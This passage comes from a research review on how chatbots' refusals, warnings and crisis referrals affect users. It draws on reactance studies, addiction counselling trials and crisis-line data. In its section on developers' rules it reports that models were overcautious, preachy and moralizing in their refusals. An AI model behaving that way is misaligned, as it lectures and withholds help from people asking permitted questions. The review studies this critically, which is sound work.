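In the same meta-analysis, the correlations with persuasion were also modest, at −0.23 for anger and −0.18 for negative thoughts. Multiplying the two correlations for anger gives a rough estimate of −0.05 for the path from forceful wording through anger to persuasion, which is very small. The correlation between anger and persuasion may also reflect prior disagreement, since someone who already disagrees with the advice is both more likely to get angry and less likely to follow it.

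*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reached similar conclusions from 35 studies of personal health messages with 10,658 participants. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that these studies showed a consistent but fairly weak link between reactance and lower persuasion, and that results varied widely between experiments. Adding more forceful features to a message did not predict a stronger reaction, so a company could not expect to solve the problem by removing words such as "must".

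Some experiments find that forceful wording has almost no effect. In *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, 1,350 people read messages about organ donation. Forceful wording raised their sense of threat by 0.1 to 0.2 points and barely changed their anger or counter-arguments. This may be because organ donation matters less to most readers than their own drinking or smoking does.

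These studies usually measure persuasion by people's attitudes or intentions. Shorey-Fennell and Magnan (2019), in *Reactance to anti-binge drinking messages*, also looked at behaviour, among 244 young adults who had never attended college. They concluded that reactance (bristling at a message) affected people's immediate intentions but might not influence their longer-term decisions, and might not outweigh the benefits of a strong message.

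People can also feel reactance towards a machine. In *Don't touch that dial*, about 500 participants responded to a smart thermostat that changed its own settings. The wording of its messages affected how threatened and angry they felt. They were also less angry when the thermostat justified a change (1.49 on the anger scale) than when it did not (1.77). Explaining a decision therefore seems to help with machines too, though changing the temperature is very different from judging a person's character, as a chatbot might.

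That gap affects most of this research. The forceful messages mainly give orders, such as "You must never mix these", rather than pass judgment, as in "responsible people don't do this". Moralizing refusals may well provoke at least as much reactance as commands do, because most people dislike being called irresponsible, but these experiments did not test that.

Research suggests some ways to soften a warning. Reynolds-Tylus describes experiments in which people felt less threatened when a message let them choose between two precautions, such as sunscreen or protective clothing, than when it recommended only one. Reminding people at the end of a message that the choice is theirs helped in some experiments but not in a set of radio advertisements. The reminder in those advertisements was under ten words long, compared with more than fifty in the earlier work, so a short "it's up to you" may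 not help much.

### Does confrontation make clients do worse?

Counselling is a closer parallel, because one person responds to another's admitted behaviour. In the 1960s and 1970s, many American addiction programmes used confrontation as a treatment. *Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (2007) recounts a case from the *Wall Street Journal* in which a company surrounded an executive with critical colleagues and threatened to fire him unless he got help. When he tried to deny having a drinking problem, the medical director told him that alcoholics were liars and that he should "shut up and listen".

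William Miller, a co-founder of motivational interviewing, tested a milder form of confrontation with his colleagues Benefield and Tonigan in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (1993). They offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session "checkup" on their drinking and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group had a directive, confrontational counsellor, another had a client-centred counsellor, and the third had to wait. Overall, participants cut their drinking by 57% within six weeks and maintained the reduction for a year.

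Clients resisted significantly more under the confrontational style, and because they were randomly assigned to a style, this is good evidence that the style caused the resistance. But the two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking. The more a therapist confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (a correlation of 0.65), and people often cite the trial for this result.

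The correlation is much weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups. The researchers randomly assigned clients to a therapy style, but they did not randomize how often a therapist confronted each client. Therapists may confront clients more when they deny having a problem, and those clients might have kept drinking anyway. The estimate is also imprecise. If it is based on the roughly 28 clients in the two groups that did not have to wait, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. The researchers also coded several therapist behaviours and found that only confrontation predicted drinking, so chance may have inflated the correlation.

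The trial's failure to find a difference between styles isn't conclusive either. With about 14 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was larger than one standard deviation, which would be very large for two short sessions. The trial could have missed a moderate harm or benefit from confrontation.

Patterson and Forgatch (1985), in *Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance*, had already addressed part of the problem of cause and effect. From videotapes of therapy, they found that clients were more likely to be uncooperative just after a therapist taught or confronted them, and less likely after the therapist supported them or helped them talk. But therapists may have been confronting clients who were already becoming difficult. So in a second study, therapists deliberately increased teaching and confronting after a baseline period,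 returned to the baseline, and then increased both again, with each client serving as their own comparison. Noncompliance went up when therapists taught and confronted more.

The researchers decided when confrontation happened, rather than leaving it to depend on the client's mood, so the therapist's behaviour very probably caused the resistance. But the study measured reactions within the session, not whether clients were better or worse off months later. It also did not separate teaching from confronting. If ordinary instruction also provokes resistance, removing the moral judgment from a refusal may not remove the resistance, and a neutral paragraph of unrequested safety advice could still irritate people.

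Resistance also provokes confrontation. In a role-play experiment published in 2005, researchers randomly assigned 32 health practitioners to interview an actor playing a smoker who was either open to change or strongly resistant. Practitioners who met the resistant smoker were more confrontational, with a median score of 2 against 0 for the others. The title of Miller's (2006) response to this experiment, *Confrontation and resistance as chicken and egg*, describes the difficulty of telling which comes first. Experiments now support both directions, and each can reinforce the other. When a counsellor confronts a client, the client can become more resistant, which can make the counsellor more confrontational.

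A chatbot might get into the same loop. A user who argues with a refusal looks more suspicious, which may prompt a sterner refusal, though nobody seems to have tested this. Such a loop would be another reason to distrust comparisons drawn from a company's records.

The largest body of evidence concerns what clients say during counselling. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 studies of 3,025 people, most of whom were not seeking treatment for their drinking or drug use. Researchers had coded recordings for clients' "change talk", which favours changing ("I can't keep waking up like this"), and "sustain talk", which favours carrying on ("everyone I know drinks this much"). They had also counted how often the counsellor broke the rules of motivational interviewing by confronting, warning or giving unrequested advice.

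Counsellors who broke the rules more often heard more sustain talk (correlation 0.16) but no less change talk. Clients who produced more sustain talk had worse outcomes later (correlation 0.19). The amount of change talk alone did not predict outcomes, although clients did slightly better when it made up a larger share of what they said. An earlier meta-analysis of 12 studies (Magill et al., 2014) also found that sustain talk predicted worse outcomes and that change talk alone did not predict better ones.

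Both links are weak, and multiplying them gives a correlation of only about 0.03 between the counsellor's rule-breaking and the client's outcome by this route. The correlations also don't establish cause. A heavy drinker who doesn't want to stop will voice plenty of sustain talk and will probably keep drinking, whatever the counsellor says. Longer sessions also contain more of each kind of talk, which inflates correlations between counts. Magill and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is observational, but still call confrontation and warnings "harmful in the context of MI", a stronger claim than their data support.

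Their studies were also poorly suited to measuring the effects of harsh treatment, because the counsellors were highly trained and closely supervised and so rarely confronted anyone. This might hide a larger effect, and the category of rule-breaking is too mixed to reveal one because it includes both insults and unrequested advice.

Early results in this field have shrunk before. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* traces the method partly to a finding that therapists' empathy predicted their clients' drinking six months later, with a correlation of 0.82. In the 2018 meta-analysis, the pooled correlation between empathy and outcomes was 0.04 in size and not statistically significant. Some of that drop may have occurred because nearly all the trained counsellors scored well on empathy, but it is still a good reason not to base a policy on the 0.65 from Miller's trial.

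Together, the experiments show that confrontation makes people argue back. A counsellor can notice this and change approach in the same session, but a chatbot's user may close the window instead of arguing, before reading anything useful.

### When a whole country hears the message

The US National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign shows that even a large effort to discourage drug use can fail. Congress gave it nearly $1 billion between 1998 and 2004, mostly to keep teenagers away from marijuana. In *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on Youths* (2008), Hornik and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative group of young people, aged 9 to 18 at the start, in four rounds. The first round included 8,117 of them and the last included 5,126.

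Most of the analyses found no effect, and the few effects they did find were the opposite of those intended. Young people who had seen more of the advertisements at one round were slightly less determined to avoid marijuana at the next, and perceived less disapproval of it among people around them. Those who had seen more at the third round were also more likely to have started using marijuana by the fourth, although the margin of error on this estimate just reached zero.

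Nearly everyone in the country saw the advertisements, so this was not a randomized trial. Hornik and colleagues compared teenagers who recalled more of the advertisements with those who recalled fewer, adjusting for many other differences, but teenagers already curious about drugs may have paid more attention. The researchers suggested reactance as one explanation for the unfavourable results. They also proposed an explanation unrelated to moral judgment, that so many warnings made marijuana use seem common. Many of the advertisements did not condemn drug users, so the campaign is better evidence that warnings can fail than that condemnation backfires.

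A later version of the campaign, *Above the Influence*, appealed to teenagers' wish to make their own decisions. Slater and colleagues (2011) studied more than 3,000 students and found that 8% of those familiar with the campaign took up marijuana, compared with 12% of the others. This fits reactance theory, but the comparison has the same weakness, because the students familiar with the campaign may have differed from the others in other ways.

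Judgment can also do harm by making people hide what they are doing. Biancarelli and colleagues (2019) interviewed 33 people in the north-eastern United States who injected drugs, many of whom said health workers treated them as less than human. To avoid this, they put off seeking care, said nothing about their drug use, played down their pain or went elsewhere. A systematic review by van Boekel and colleagues (2013) found that health professionals generally held negative views of patients with drug and alcohol problems, and that these views worsened the care those patients received.

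The interviews can't show how many people avoid care for this reason, or how much worse their health is as a result. But unlike the correlations from counselling, they describe the causal step directly, with people saying they stayed away because of how staff had treated them. This behaviour carries over easily to chatbots. A doctor can see needle marks or order a blood test, but a chatbot has only what the user types to go on. Someone who has learned that the word "MDMA" brings a lecture can ask instead whether it is safe to drink while dancing in a hot club, and get an answer that leaves out the most important risk.

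Users may mind a chatbot's opinion less than a nurse's, but hiding something from a chatbot takes no effort, and nobody will notice.

### The case for judgment

Smoking is the best evidence that social disapproval can improve health. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, but fewer than 13% did by the early 2020s. During that time, smoking went from normal at work, on planes and in hospitals to something people did outside. Some of this change was deliberate. From the start of the 1990s, California's tobacco programme tried to make smoking socially unacceptable, a strategy known as denormalization. Alamar and Glantz (2006) compared American states and found that a 10% rise in an index of how unacceptable people considered smoking was associated with a 3.7% fall in cigarette consumption.

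The decline had many other causes, including taxes, smoking bans, limits on advertising and better help with quitting. Disapproval is hard to separate from these, because a population that dislikes smoking is more willing to tax and ban it, and a ban makes smoking look less normal. Still, disapproval probably contributed something, because people care what their families and colleagues think of them.

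In *Stigma and the ethics of public health* (2008), the ethicist Ronald Bayer used smoking to question whether stigma always harms public health. During the AIDS epidemic, public health officials had concluded that stigma always spreads disease because it drives people away from care, and this belief had become almost automatic in the field. Bayer argued that if stigmatizing smokers stops enough people from smoking, officials have to weigh the lives saved against the suffering the stigma causes, instead of assuming that stigma never works.

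The legal scholar Scott Burris replied that stigma should not count as an ordinary policy tool, because it works through shame and degrades its targets. Making a behaviour less acceptable need not involve shaming or degrading people. Bell and colleagues (2010) raised a more practical objection, that people who still smoke are increasingly poor or otherwise disadvantaged, and that stigma may discourage them from seeking medical help. A society could accept both objections and still disapprove of smoking.

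Even if Bayer is right, his argument gives little support to a moralizing refusal. Disapproval changed smoking over decades, through people whose opinions smokers valued, and in public. A chatbot's judgment comes from a product, in private. It also reaches someone who has already asked about the behaviour, whereas much of the benefit of denormalization may come from people who never start.

A better argument for bluntness comes from patients. Oeltjen, Knigge and colleagues (2026), in *Service users' perspectives on acute, outreach and outpatient psychiatric crisis interventions*, interviewed 25 people in Bremen, Germany, who had recently dealt with a crisis team. One man, who had gone to the service because of suicidal thoughts, said a doctor had firmly "confronted" him with his severe depression, suicidal thoughts and use of several drugs. He found this helpful, which he attributed to his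 strict upbringing and time in the military. Another patient, who had not wanted to die, said it didn't really help when a psychologist bluntly pointed out that nobody dies of a panic attack.

Most of those interviewed valued calm, empathetic staff who explained what would happen next. One was glad that the team did not act as though she had done something wrong, and another was grateful to hear there was no need to feel ashamed. But too little direction could also hurt. One patient recalled a staff member repeating "you have to know what you need now" when the patient had no idea, and called the experience terrible. A chatbot trained to avoid any hint of pressure could also give too little direction.

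People evidently differ in how much directness they want. Research on psychotherapy also suggests that patients with low resistance do better with directive treatment, and highly resistant patients with a less directive approach. A therapist has time to find out how resistant a patient is, but a chatbot refusing a stranger's first message doesn't, so it has to use the style that will do the least damage if it doesn't suit the person.

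### A clear warning without condemnation

The patient who welcomed confrontation described a doctor who gave him a diagnosis and told him plainly how serious it was. Nothing in his account suggests that the doctor called him weak or irresponsible, so his experience supports frankness about danger rather than moral judgment.

Much of the evidence blurs this distinction. Magill and colleagues count both warnings and confrontation as rule-breaking, and reactance experiments mix orders with exaggerated claims. A developer who read the research carelessly might conclude that a chatbot should never warn people. The chatbot would then answer the question about MDMA and alcohol without the warning the person needs.

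Four possible sentences show how the elements come apart:

| Sentence | States the risk | Gives an order | Condemns the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alcohol with MDMA puts extra strain on your heart." | Yes | No | No |
| "You must not drink alcohol with MDMA." | No | Yes | No |
| "Only an irresponsible person would mix them." | No | No | Yes |
| "It's safest not to drink with it, because alcohol can hide how unwell you are getting." | Yes | No | No |

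The last sentence still recommends something, but gives a reason and leaves the decision to the reader. It resembles the low-pressure messages in the reactance experiments, and also the advice doctors give smokers, which can be firm without being insulting.

Condemnation adds no information about the danger. If it helps, it must do so by making the person ashamed enough to stop, but the people Biancarelli and colleagues interviewed were trying to avoid shame. We don't know whether one condemning sentence from a chatbot would change anyone's behaviour. But a chatbot can give the warning without condemning the person, so a developer gives up very little by leaving the condemnation out.

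The argument against moralizing is strongest for questions about drugs, self-harm and eating disorders, where the person asking is also the one at risk. It is less clear when someone asks for help to hurt a former partner. Telling them that it would be wrong is honest and may be what a friend would say. None of the trials above tested moral judgment on people who meant to harm someone else, and most participants were mainly harming themselves.

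### What developers tell their models

AI developers have mostly reached the same view, at least in their written rules. In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which told its models to keep refusals to about a sentence, never be preachy, and not make accusations about the user's motives. GPT-4o, released the same month, mostly refused this way in the survey by Li and colleagues. It rarely judged the request, but it also rarely gave a reason. Stopping a model from preaching can therefore leave users with unexplained refusals, the kind they like least.

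Under the more demanding 2025 versions of the Model Spec, a model that declines should say openly that it is not helping, avoid assuming bad intentions or judging the user unnecessarily, and suggest a safer alternative where one makes sense. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly lists "lecturing or moralizing when no one asked" and assuming bad intent on thin evidence among the ways a model can be too cautious.

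Companies have also begun to treat preachiness as a product fault. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it said users had found the previous model overcautious and preachy on sensitive topics. It said the new model would refuse less often and moralize less before answering. A company can make a change like this in response to complaints, without any evidence about harm.

Despite the rules, Li and colleagues found negative judgments in most refusals by GPT-5.3 and by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about two weeks after the constitution. This doesn't prove the models broke their rules, because the survey used mostly harmful prompts and defined negative judgment broadly, while both companies object mainly to needless or unprompted judgment. A fairer test would use requests from people who are mostly a danger to themselves, and would count warnings about the risk separately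 from judgments of the person.

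## Do people who are referred to professional help get it?

A chatbot that declines a request often tells the person to contact a doctor, a therapist or a crisis line. Most people who see such a referral probably don't act on it, although those who do reach a crisis line usually feel better by the end of the conversation. Researchers have tried using more persuasive messages to get people to act on referrals, with mixed results. Hospital staff had more success when they started the treatment themselves, which is much harder for a chatbot to do.

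### Where people drop out

A referral helps only if the person sees it, tries to contact the service, gets through to someone and benefits from the conversation. Some people drop out at each step, so the share who are helped is the success rates of all four steps multiplied together.

Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots made a referral in every conversation in which someone said they were thinking about suicide. The closest estimate of how many people would try the service they were referred to comes from *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019), a trial with users of the mental health app Koko whose posts suggested that they were in danger. Among those who received only a list of crisis services, 16% later said they had tried one, counting everyone who ignored the follow-up question as not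 having tried.

The benefit can be estimated from surveys of people who used the chat service of the main US crisis line, now called the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. By the end of the chat, 45% of suicidal users said they felt less suicidal, according to a review by Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026), *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts*. The 85% answer rate is only an assumption, because the rate varies by service and hour.

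| Step | Share who get past it | People left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot makes a referral | 100% | 1,000 | Measured in scripted conversations |
| The person tries a service | 16% | 161 | Measured on Koko, by self-report |
| Someone answers | 85% | 137 | Assumed |
| The person feels less suicidal by the end | 45% | 62 | Measured among chat users who completed a survey |

On these figures, about 62 of the 1,000 people would contact a service and feel less suicidal afterwards. But if the Koko users who answered the follow-up question were typical of everyone, 40% tried a service, and the total would be about 152. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because the other users didn't report whether they tried a service.

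This calculation is only an illustration, because each share comes from a different group of people. Some of the 62 would have felt better without the referral, and some of the others may have talked to a friend or saved the number for later. Still, it shows that the largest loss occurs because most people never make contact. Even if every answered conversation helped, the total would be only 137.

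Many people decline or don't use referrals from human staff too. In *Identifying at-risk individuals for diseases of despair*, staff on a telephone service screened callers for several health problems and found 98 at risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and 48 callers accepted a referral for it. Accepting a referral is also easier than attending the service. In *The impact of structured care versus usual care on service uptake*, staff on an Australian cancer helpline offered distressed callers a referral, and 39% of the patients and 28% of the carers attended the service.

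### Can a better message persuade people to make contact?

The Koko trial tested whether a short message could persuade more people to use a crisis service. In 2017, the app's software and moderators flagged 1,580 users as possibly in crisis, and all of them saw the list of services. The app had randomly assigned about half of them to also rate how likely they were to use the services. Those who did not answer "very likely" saw a menu of common reasons for not using them. Tapping a reason brought up a few sentences in reply. The most common choices were "I just want to chat" (53%) and "Don't want police called" (43%).

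Of those who answered a follow-up question sent several hours later, 49% of the group with the extra step said they had tried a service, compared with 40% of the group without it. If everyone who did not answer is counted as not having tried one, the figures fall to 21% and 16%. At those rates, about 23 people would have to receive the extra step for one more person to try a service.

Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues tried a similar message on the website of 113, the Dutch national helpline (*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, 2024). The site has an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts. About 70% of those who complete it score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

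The researchers randomized 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who had not said they were very likely to call the helpline. Everyone chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. One group then read general advice, and the other read a friendly reply to their own reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. The tailored reply did not increase use of the helpline link.

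| | Koko | Dutch helpline |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | App users whose posts suggested a crisis | People with severe suicidal thoughts, except those very likely to call |
| Comparison group | Saw a list of services | Chose a reason for not calling, then read general advice |
| Outcome | Said hours later that they had tried a service | Used a link to the helpline immediately |
| Used it, with tailored message | 48.9% | 33.1% |
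| Used it, without tailored message | 39.8% | 35.7% |
| Did not complete the study | 59% | 37% |

The comparison groups may explain much of the difference. On Koko, only the treated group had to say how likely they were to use a service, and that question alone may have prompted some people to act. In the Dutch trial, both groups answered a question about their reluctance, so any benefit of asking would have raised the figures for both groups. Jaroszewski and colleagues also found that people who explored more of the reasons were no more likely to use a service, which suggests that the text of the replies may have mattered less than the rest of the exchange.

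The Dutch participants were probably also harder to persuade, because they had already found the helpline's website and didn't want to call. On Koko, the treated group's result included the 22% who said they were very likely to use the services and skipped the persuasive text. The two messages also addressed different doubts. In the Dutch trial, the most common reason for not calling was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough". Koko's designers left out the similar belief that a person was in no danger, because they couldn't tell whether it was mistaken and didn't want to seem dismissive.

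The Koko result may also be too favourable because it relies on self-reports. A third of the flagged users denied being in crisis, and most of these said the software had misjudged them or they had been writing about someone else. Yet among those who answered the follow-up question, 41% of the people who said they had been misjudged and 48% of those who said they were writing about someone else reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some had been hiding a crisis. But some may instead have given a friendly app the answer they thought was expected, and people who had just discussed their reluctance with it may have been more inclined to do so.

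Chance could also account for part of the gap. The margins of error allow for a rise of roughly 2 to 17 percentage points on Koko, and for anywhere from a 9-point fall to a 4-point rise in the Dutch trial, so a benefit of 2 to 4 points would fit both. Harvard University's *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 3)* might have helped resolve this, but the researchers stopped it because they could not recruit enough people.

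The tailored message did raise the Dutch participants' stated likelihood of later contacting the helpline, from 2.41 to 2.78 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.40 to 2.55 in the other group. The helpline is anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether anyone called. Intentions do predict behaviour to some extent. On Koko, 69% of those who said they were very likely to use a service later reported doing so, compared with 43% of the rest. But the difference between the Dutch groups, about a fifth of a point, would probably produce few extra calls.

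The most useful clue in the Dutch trial may be how often both groups used the link. Even if everyone who dropped out counts as a non-user, the rates were 20% and 24%, at least twice the usual rate for the self-test, even though the researchers had excluded the people most likely to call. Study volunteers may be more open to help than other visitors. But the trial also ended with a choice between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", and a prominent button may lead more people to use the link than a well-written paragraph does. The trial can't confirm this, because every participant who reached the end saw the buttons.

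### When people don't believe a crisis line will help

Repeating a referral may achieve very little with people who have already decided whether to seek help. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) spent two weeks following 74 American adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. Participants answered several short surveys a day on their phones. When someone reported more than minimal suicidal intent, ResourceBot offered crisis services and tried to address any objections, much as Koko had done.

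ResourceBot sent 221 prompts to 36 people, who responded to 192. An hour after each response, the app asked whether they had used a crisis service. Participants completed 165 of these follow-up surveys, and none reported using a crisis service. In 46% of the surveys, they said they had not thought it would help, and in 42%, they said they had handled things on their own.

The result is somewhat less bad than it sounds. In a separate daily survey, three participants reported using some form of crisis support, though one of them meant group therapy. An hour is also a short time to decide to call, and the prompt appeared at fairly low levels of intent. Only 35 people responded to ResourceBot. If 8% of such people would normally use a service after a prompt, a group that small would still contain no users about one time in 20. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether ResourceBot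 had any effect.

Still, participants' low expectations came partly from experience. The 25 who had called a crisis line before the study rated its helpfulness at 1.1 on average on a scale from 0 to 5, and the 16 who had texted one rated it 1.2. During the study, participants opened the details of services listed in the app 199 times, so many of them knew where to find help but didn't get in touch.

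Giving people something useful to do on the spot might work better. *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias et al., 2023) tested this idea in a randomized trial on social media, where platforms commonly respond to a search for "suicide" by displaying crisis lines. The trial compared that response with a single-session intervention, a self-help exercise that a person completes in one sitting. Higher uptake of the exercise wouldn't necessarily mean that it helps more people, because someone can start it without leaving the app or speaking to a stranger, while calling a crisis line requires both.

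*Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, 2022) describes 5-to-8-minute exercises of this kind, on topics such as planning an enjoyable activity, seeing a stressful situation differently and coping without self-harm. Between a quarter and just over half of those who started an exercise finished it. People who finished reported substantially less hopelessness or self-hatred than at the start, and those who had been harming themselves were more willing to stop.

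But there was no comparison group, and the figures leave out everyone who gave up partway through. Longer versions of two exercises have done well in randomized trials. In a trial with 2,452 adolescents, those who did a 20-to-30-minute exercise had less depression three months later than those who did a supportive alternative. A chatbot could offer such an exercise while a person decides whether to call, but evidence that it can replace talking to a counsellor is lacking.

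### What happens after someone gets through

Most people who talk to a crisis line seem to feel better by the end. Spahn and colleagues reviewed nine studies of telephone services and seven of text-based ones, from countries including the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Lebanon. Distress or suicidal thoughts generally fell during conversations with counsellors, whether callers, counsellors or independent listeners rated them. The least encouraging result came from a moderated forum where suicidal people talked to each other. Of its users, 35% felt better afterwards, 12% felt worse and most of the rest reported no change.

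Most of these studies compared people before and after a conversation, with no comparison group of people who did not call. People tend to call when they feel at their worst, and some would feel better half an hour later anyway. A study of 1,507 monitored calls gives better evidence that counsellors make a difference. Callers ended up less depressed, less suicidal and more hopeful if their counsellor had received a particular training in suicide intervention. If calls only gave people time to calm down, the counsellor's training shouldn't have mattered.

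In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal callers about two weeks after their calls. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because counsellors invited callers to take part at the end of the call, which excluded anyone who had already hung up in frustration. Counsellors also did not invite callers who needed emergency services.

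The ResourceBot study has the opposite bias. It recruited people who were still having suicidal thoughts, so it would have missed former callers who had recovered. People's actual view of how helpful crisis lines are must fall somewhere between a 98% approval rate and a score of 1.1 out of 5, but we can't tell where from these studies.

The benefit may also fade. An earlier American study found that callers' hopelessness continued to fall in the weeks after the call but their intent to die did not, and 43% had suicidal thoughts again. Across communities, a 1997 analysis of 14 studies found that suicide prevention centres had a protective effect, but RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* concluded that no empirical study had shown that hotlines reduce a community's suicide rate. Both positions are understandable, because places with and without a crisis line also differ in many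 other ways. The evidence that hotlines relieve callers' distress during the conversation is much stronger than the evidence that they prevent deaths.

### From a crisis line to longer-term care

How often callers follow through on referrals from crisis lines gives some idea of how often people would see a therapist after a chatbot tells them to. Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, interviewed 376 suicidal callers and 278 callers in other kinds of crisis, all of whom had received a referral. About two weeks after the call, 44% of the suicidal callers had followed through.

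The 44% covers referrals of every kind, including those to social services and other telephone lines, though some summaries, such as the one in Spahn and colleagues, describe it as the share of callers who used mental health care. Among suicidal callers referred to mental health care, 52% used some, though often not from the provider the counsellor had suggested.

The average also combines very different rates. When the counsellor referred suicidal callers back to a therapist or clinic they already knew, 68% went, compared with 14% of those referred to a new service. Among suicidal callers already in treatment, 78% used mental health care from any provider after the call, compared with 24% of those who were not in treatment.

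These referrals mostly seem to have returned people to care they already had, and many might have kept their next appointment anyway. A chatbot that tells someone without a therapist to find one is making the kind of referral that 14% of callers acted on. Those callers had also just spoken to a trained counsellor and agreed to an interview, so the figure for chatbot users could well be lower. The systematic review *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* rates the study at high risk of bias.

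Among callers who used no mental health care, more than half thought the problem would pass or they could deal with it themselves. Money was an obstacle for 41% of the suicidal callers in this group. Encouragement alone won't help people afford treatment, but a chatbot might be able to help by looking for free services.

### Fear of the police and loss of privacy

Some people avoid crisis lines because they expect the police to come to their home. Besides the 43% on Koko, 17 of the 74 people in the ResourceBot study gave this as a reason for not calling in future. Others fear being taken to hospital against their will, and teenagers may worry that an adult will tell their parents.

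These fears have some basis. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016) describes a policy that lets US counsellors send emergency services without a caller's consent, but only if no less intrusive option would keep the caller alive. An evaluation of eight crisis centres, published before this policy, found that they varied considerably in how they handled callers at imminent risk.

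Koko told worried users that such interventions happen in fewer than 1% of cases. That figure probably reassures most people, but it is an average over all contacts, including many from people in no immediate danger. The chance must be higher for someone about to attempt suicide. A chatbot that promises complete confidentiality would therefore mislead the people whose confidentiality is most likely to be broken. It could instead say that counsellors rarely involve emergency services, and explain when they do.

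People may also leave if a service asks who they are. Spahn and colleagues report that asking for personal information before the chat on a Canadian suicide prevention website caused many users to drop out. A chatbot that collected a name, address and medical history before connecting someone to help might lose them for the same reason.

### Can a referral make things worse?

*Impact of online mental health screening tools on help-seeking* (Jacobson, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2022) examined the searches of 126,060 people who had reached an online mental health questionnaire through Bing. Among people who had not yet searched for ways to end their lives after using the questionnaire, those whose questionnaire included a referral to in-person care were 1.73 times as likely to do so at any given time (hazard ratio 1.73).

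The study was observational, so it doesn't show that the referrals caused the searches. Websites that recommend a clinic may attract people who are already in more danger.

An example with invented numbers shows how that alone could raise the ratio. Suppose that referrals have no effect, and that 5% of people in severe distress later search for suicide methods, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. Two questionnaires attract 1,000 people each. The one with a referral attracts 250 people in severe distress, and the one without attracts 100. About 16 people in the first group would later search for suicide methods, compared with 9 or 10 in the second. The ratio is about 1.7, close to the published result.

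The result could also be due to chance. The researchers looked at several features of the questionnaires and six kinds of later search. If they made 30 independent comparisons and none of the features had any real effect, they would still have about a one in five chance of finding at least one result this strong. The questionnaire features were also poor at predicting who would search for suicide methods.

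Referrals could still do harm. Someone who learns they need a therapist, and then finds they can't afford one, might feel more hopeless than before. Tang and colleagues' interviews show that a generic referral can feel like a rejection. The study is a good reason to test referrals in randomized trials, as Jacobson and colleagues recommend, but not to stop making them.

### Naming a service, connecting someone or starting the care

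In an active referral, the helper takes over some of the steps that people otherwise fail to complete. The best-known test is a trial that D'Onofrio and colleagues published in 2015, *Emergency Department-Initiated Buprenorphine/Naloxone Treatment for Opioid Dependence*. They randomly assigned 329 patients with opioid dependence at an American hospital to one of three approaches:

- Staff gave the patient a list of treatment services. After 30 days, 37% were in treatment.
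- Staff had a brief motivational conversation with the patient, then contacted a treatment service and helped with insurance and transport. After 30 days, 45% were in treatment.
- Staff had the same kind of conversation and started the patient on buprenorphine, a medicine that relieves withdrawal and craving, with follow-up appointments at the hospital's primary care clinic. After 30 days, 78% were in treatment.

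Patients who started buprenorphine also reported a larger fall in illicit opioid use, from 5.4 days a week to 0.9, versus 5.4 to 2.3 among those who received the list. But urine tests showed no significant difference between the groups.

The trial is strong evidence for starting treatment immediately, but not for assisted referral. The 8-point gap between patients given a list and those given an assisted referral could be due to chance. The buprenorphine group also had an advantage in the main outcome, because the study's own treatment counted as being in treatment. That treatment lasted 10 weeks, and in a later follow-up the groups no longer differed significantly at 6 or 12 months.

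Brief interventions for alcohol use, which rely on conversation, also don't seem to get many more people into treatment, though they may still reduce drinking. *Specialty substance use disorder services following brief alcohol intervention* (Glass and colleagues, 2015) combined nine randomized trials with 1,930 participants. People who had received a brief intervention were 1.08 times as likely to use alcohol treatment services as people who hadn't, with a margin of error from 0.92 to 1.28. The five trials that included specific efforts to refer people gave the same estimate with a wider margin.

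The cancer helpline trial also found no clear gain from having staff follow a structured approach to assessing and referring distressed callers. Patients were about as likely to use a referral as those who received usual care. A better-organized referral does not necessarily remove whatever stops people from following it.

Other services keep in touch with people instead of sending them elsewhere. *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues) evaluated a programme in which crisis centres phoned suicidal callers again after their first call. Of the callers interviewed, 80% said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves. This figure is based on the callers' own judgement, and the study had no comparison group without follow-up calls. But follow-up calls avoid one of the weakest steps in a referral, because the person doesn't have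 to make the next contact.

*Developing and Testing Crisis Line Facilitation (CLF) to Encourage Help-Seeking in Adults* (Ilgen, Stewart and colleagues, 2021) describes work with patients in hospital after a suicidal crisis to prepare them to use a crisis line in future. The preparation includes a practice call with a therapist, so the patient learns what a call is like while someone they know is in the room. This may be easier than calling for the first time in the middle of a crisis.

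### What a chatbot could do

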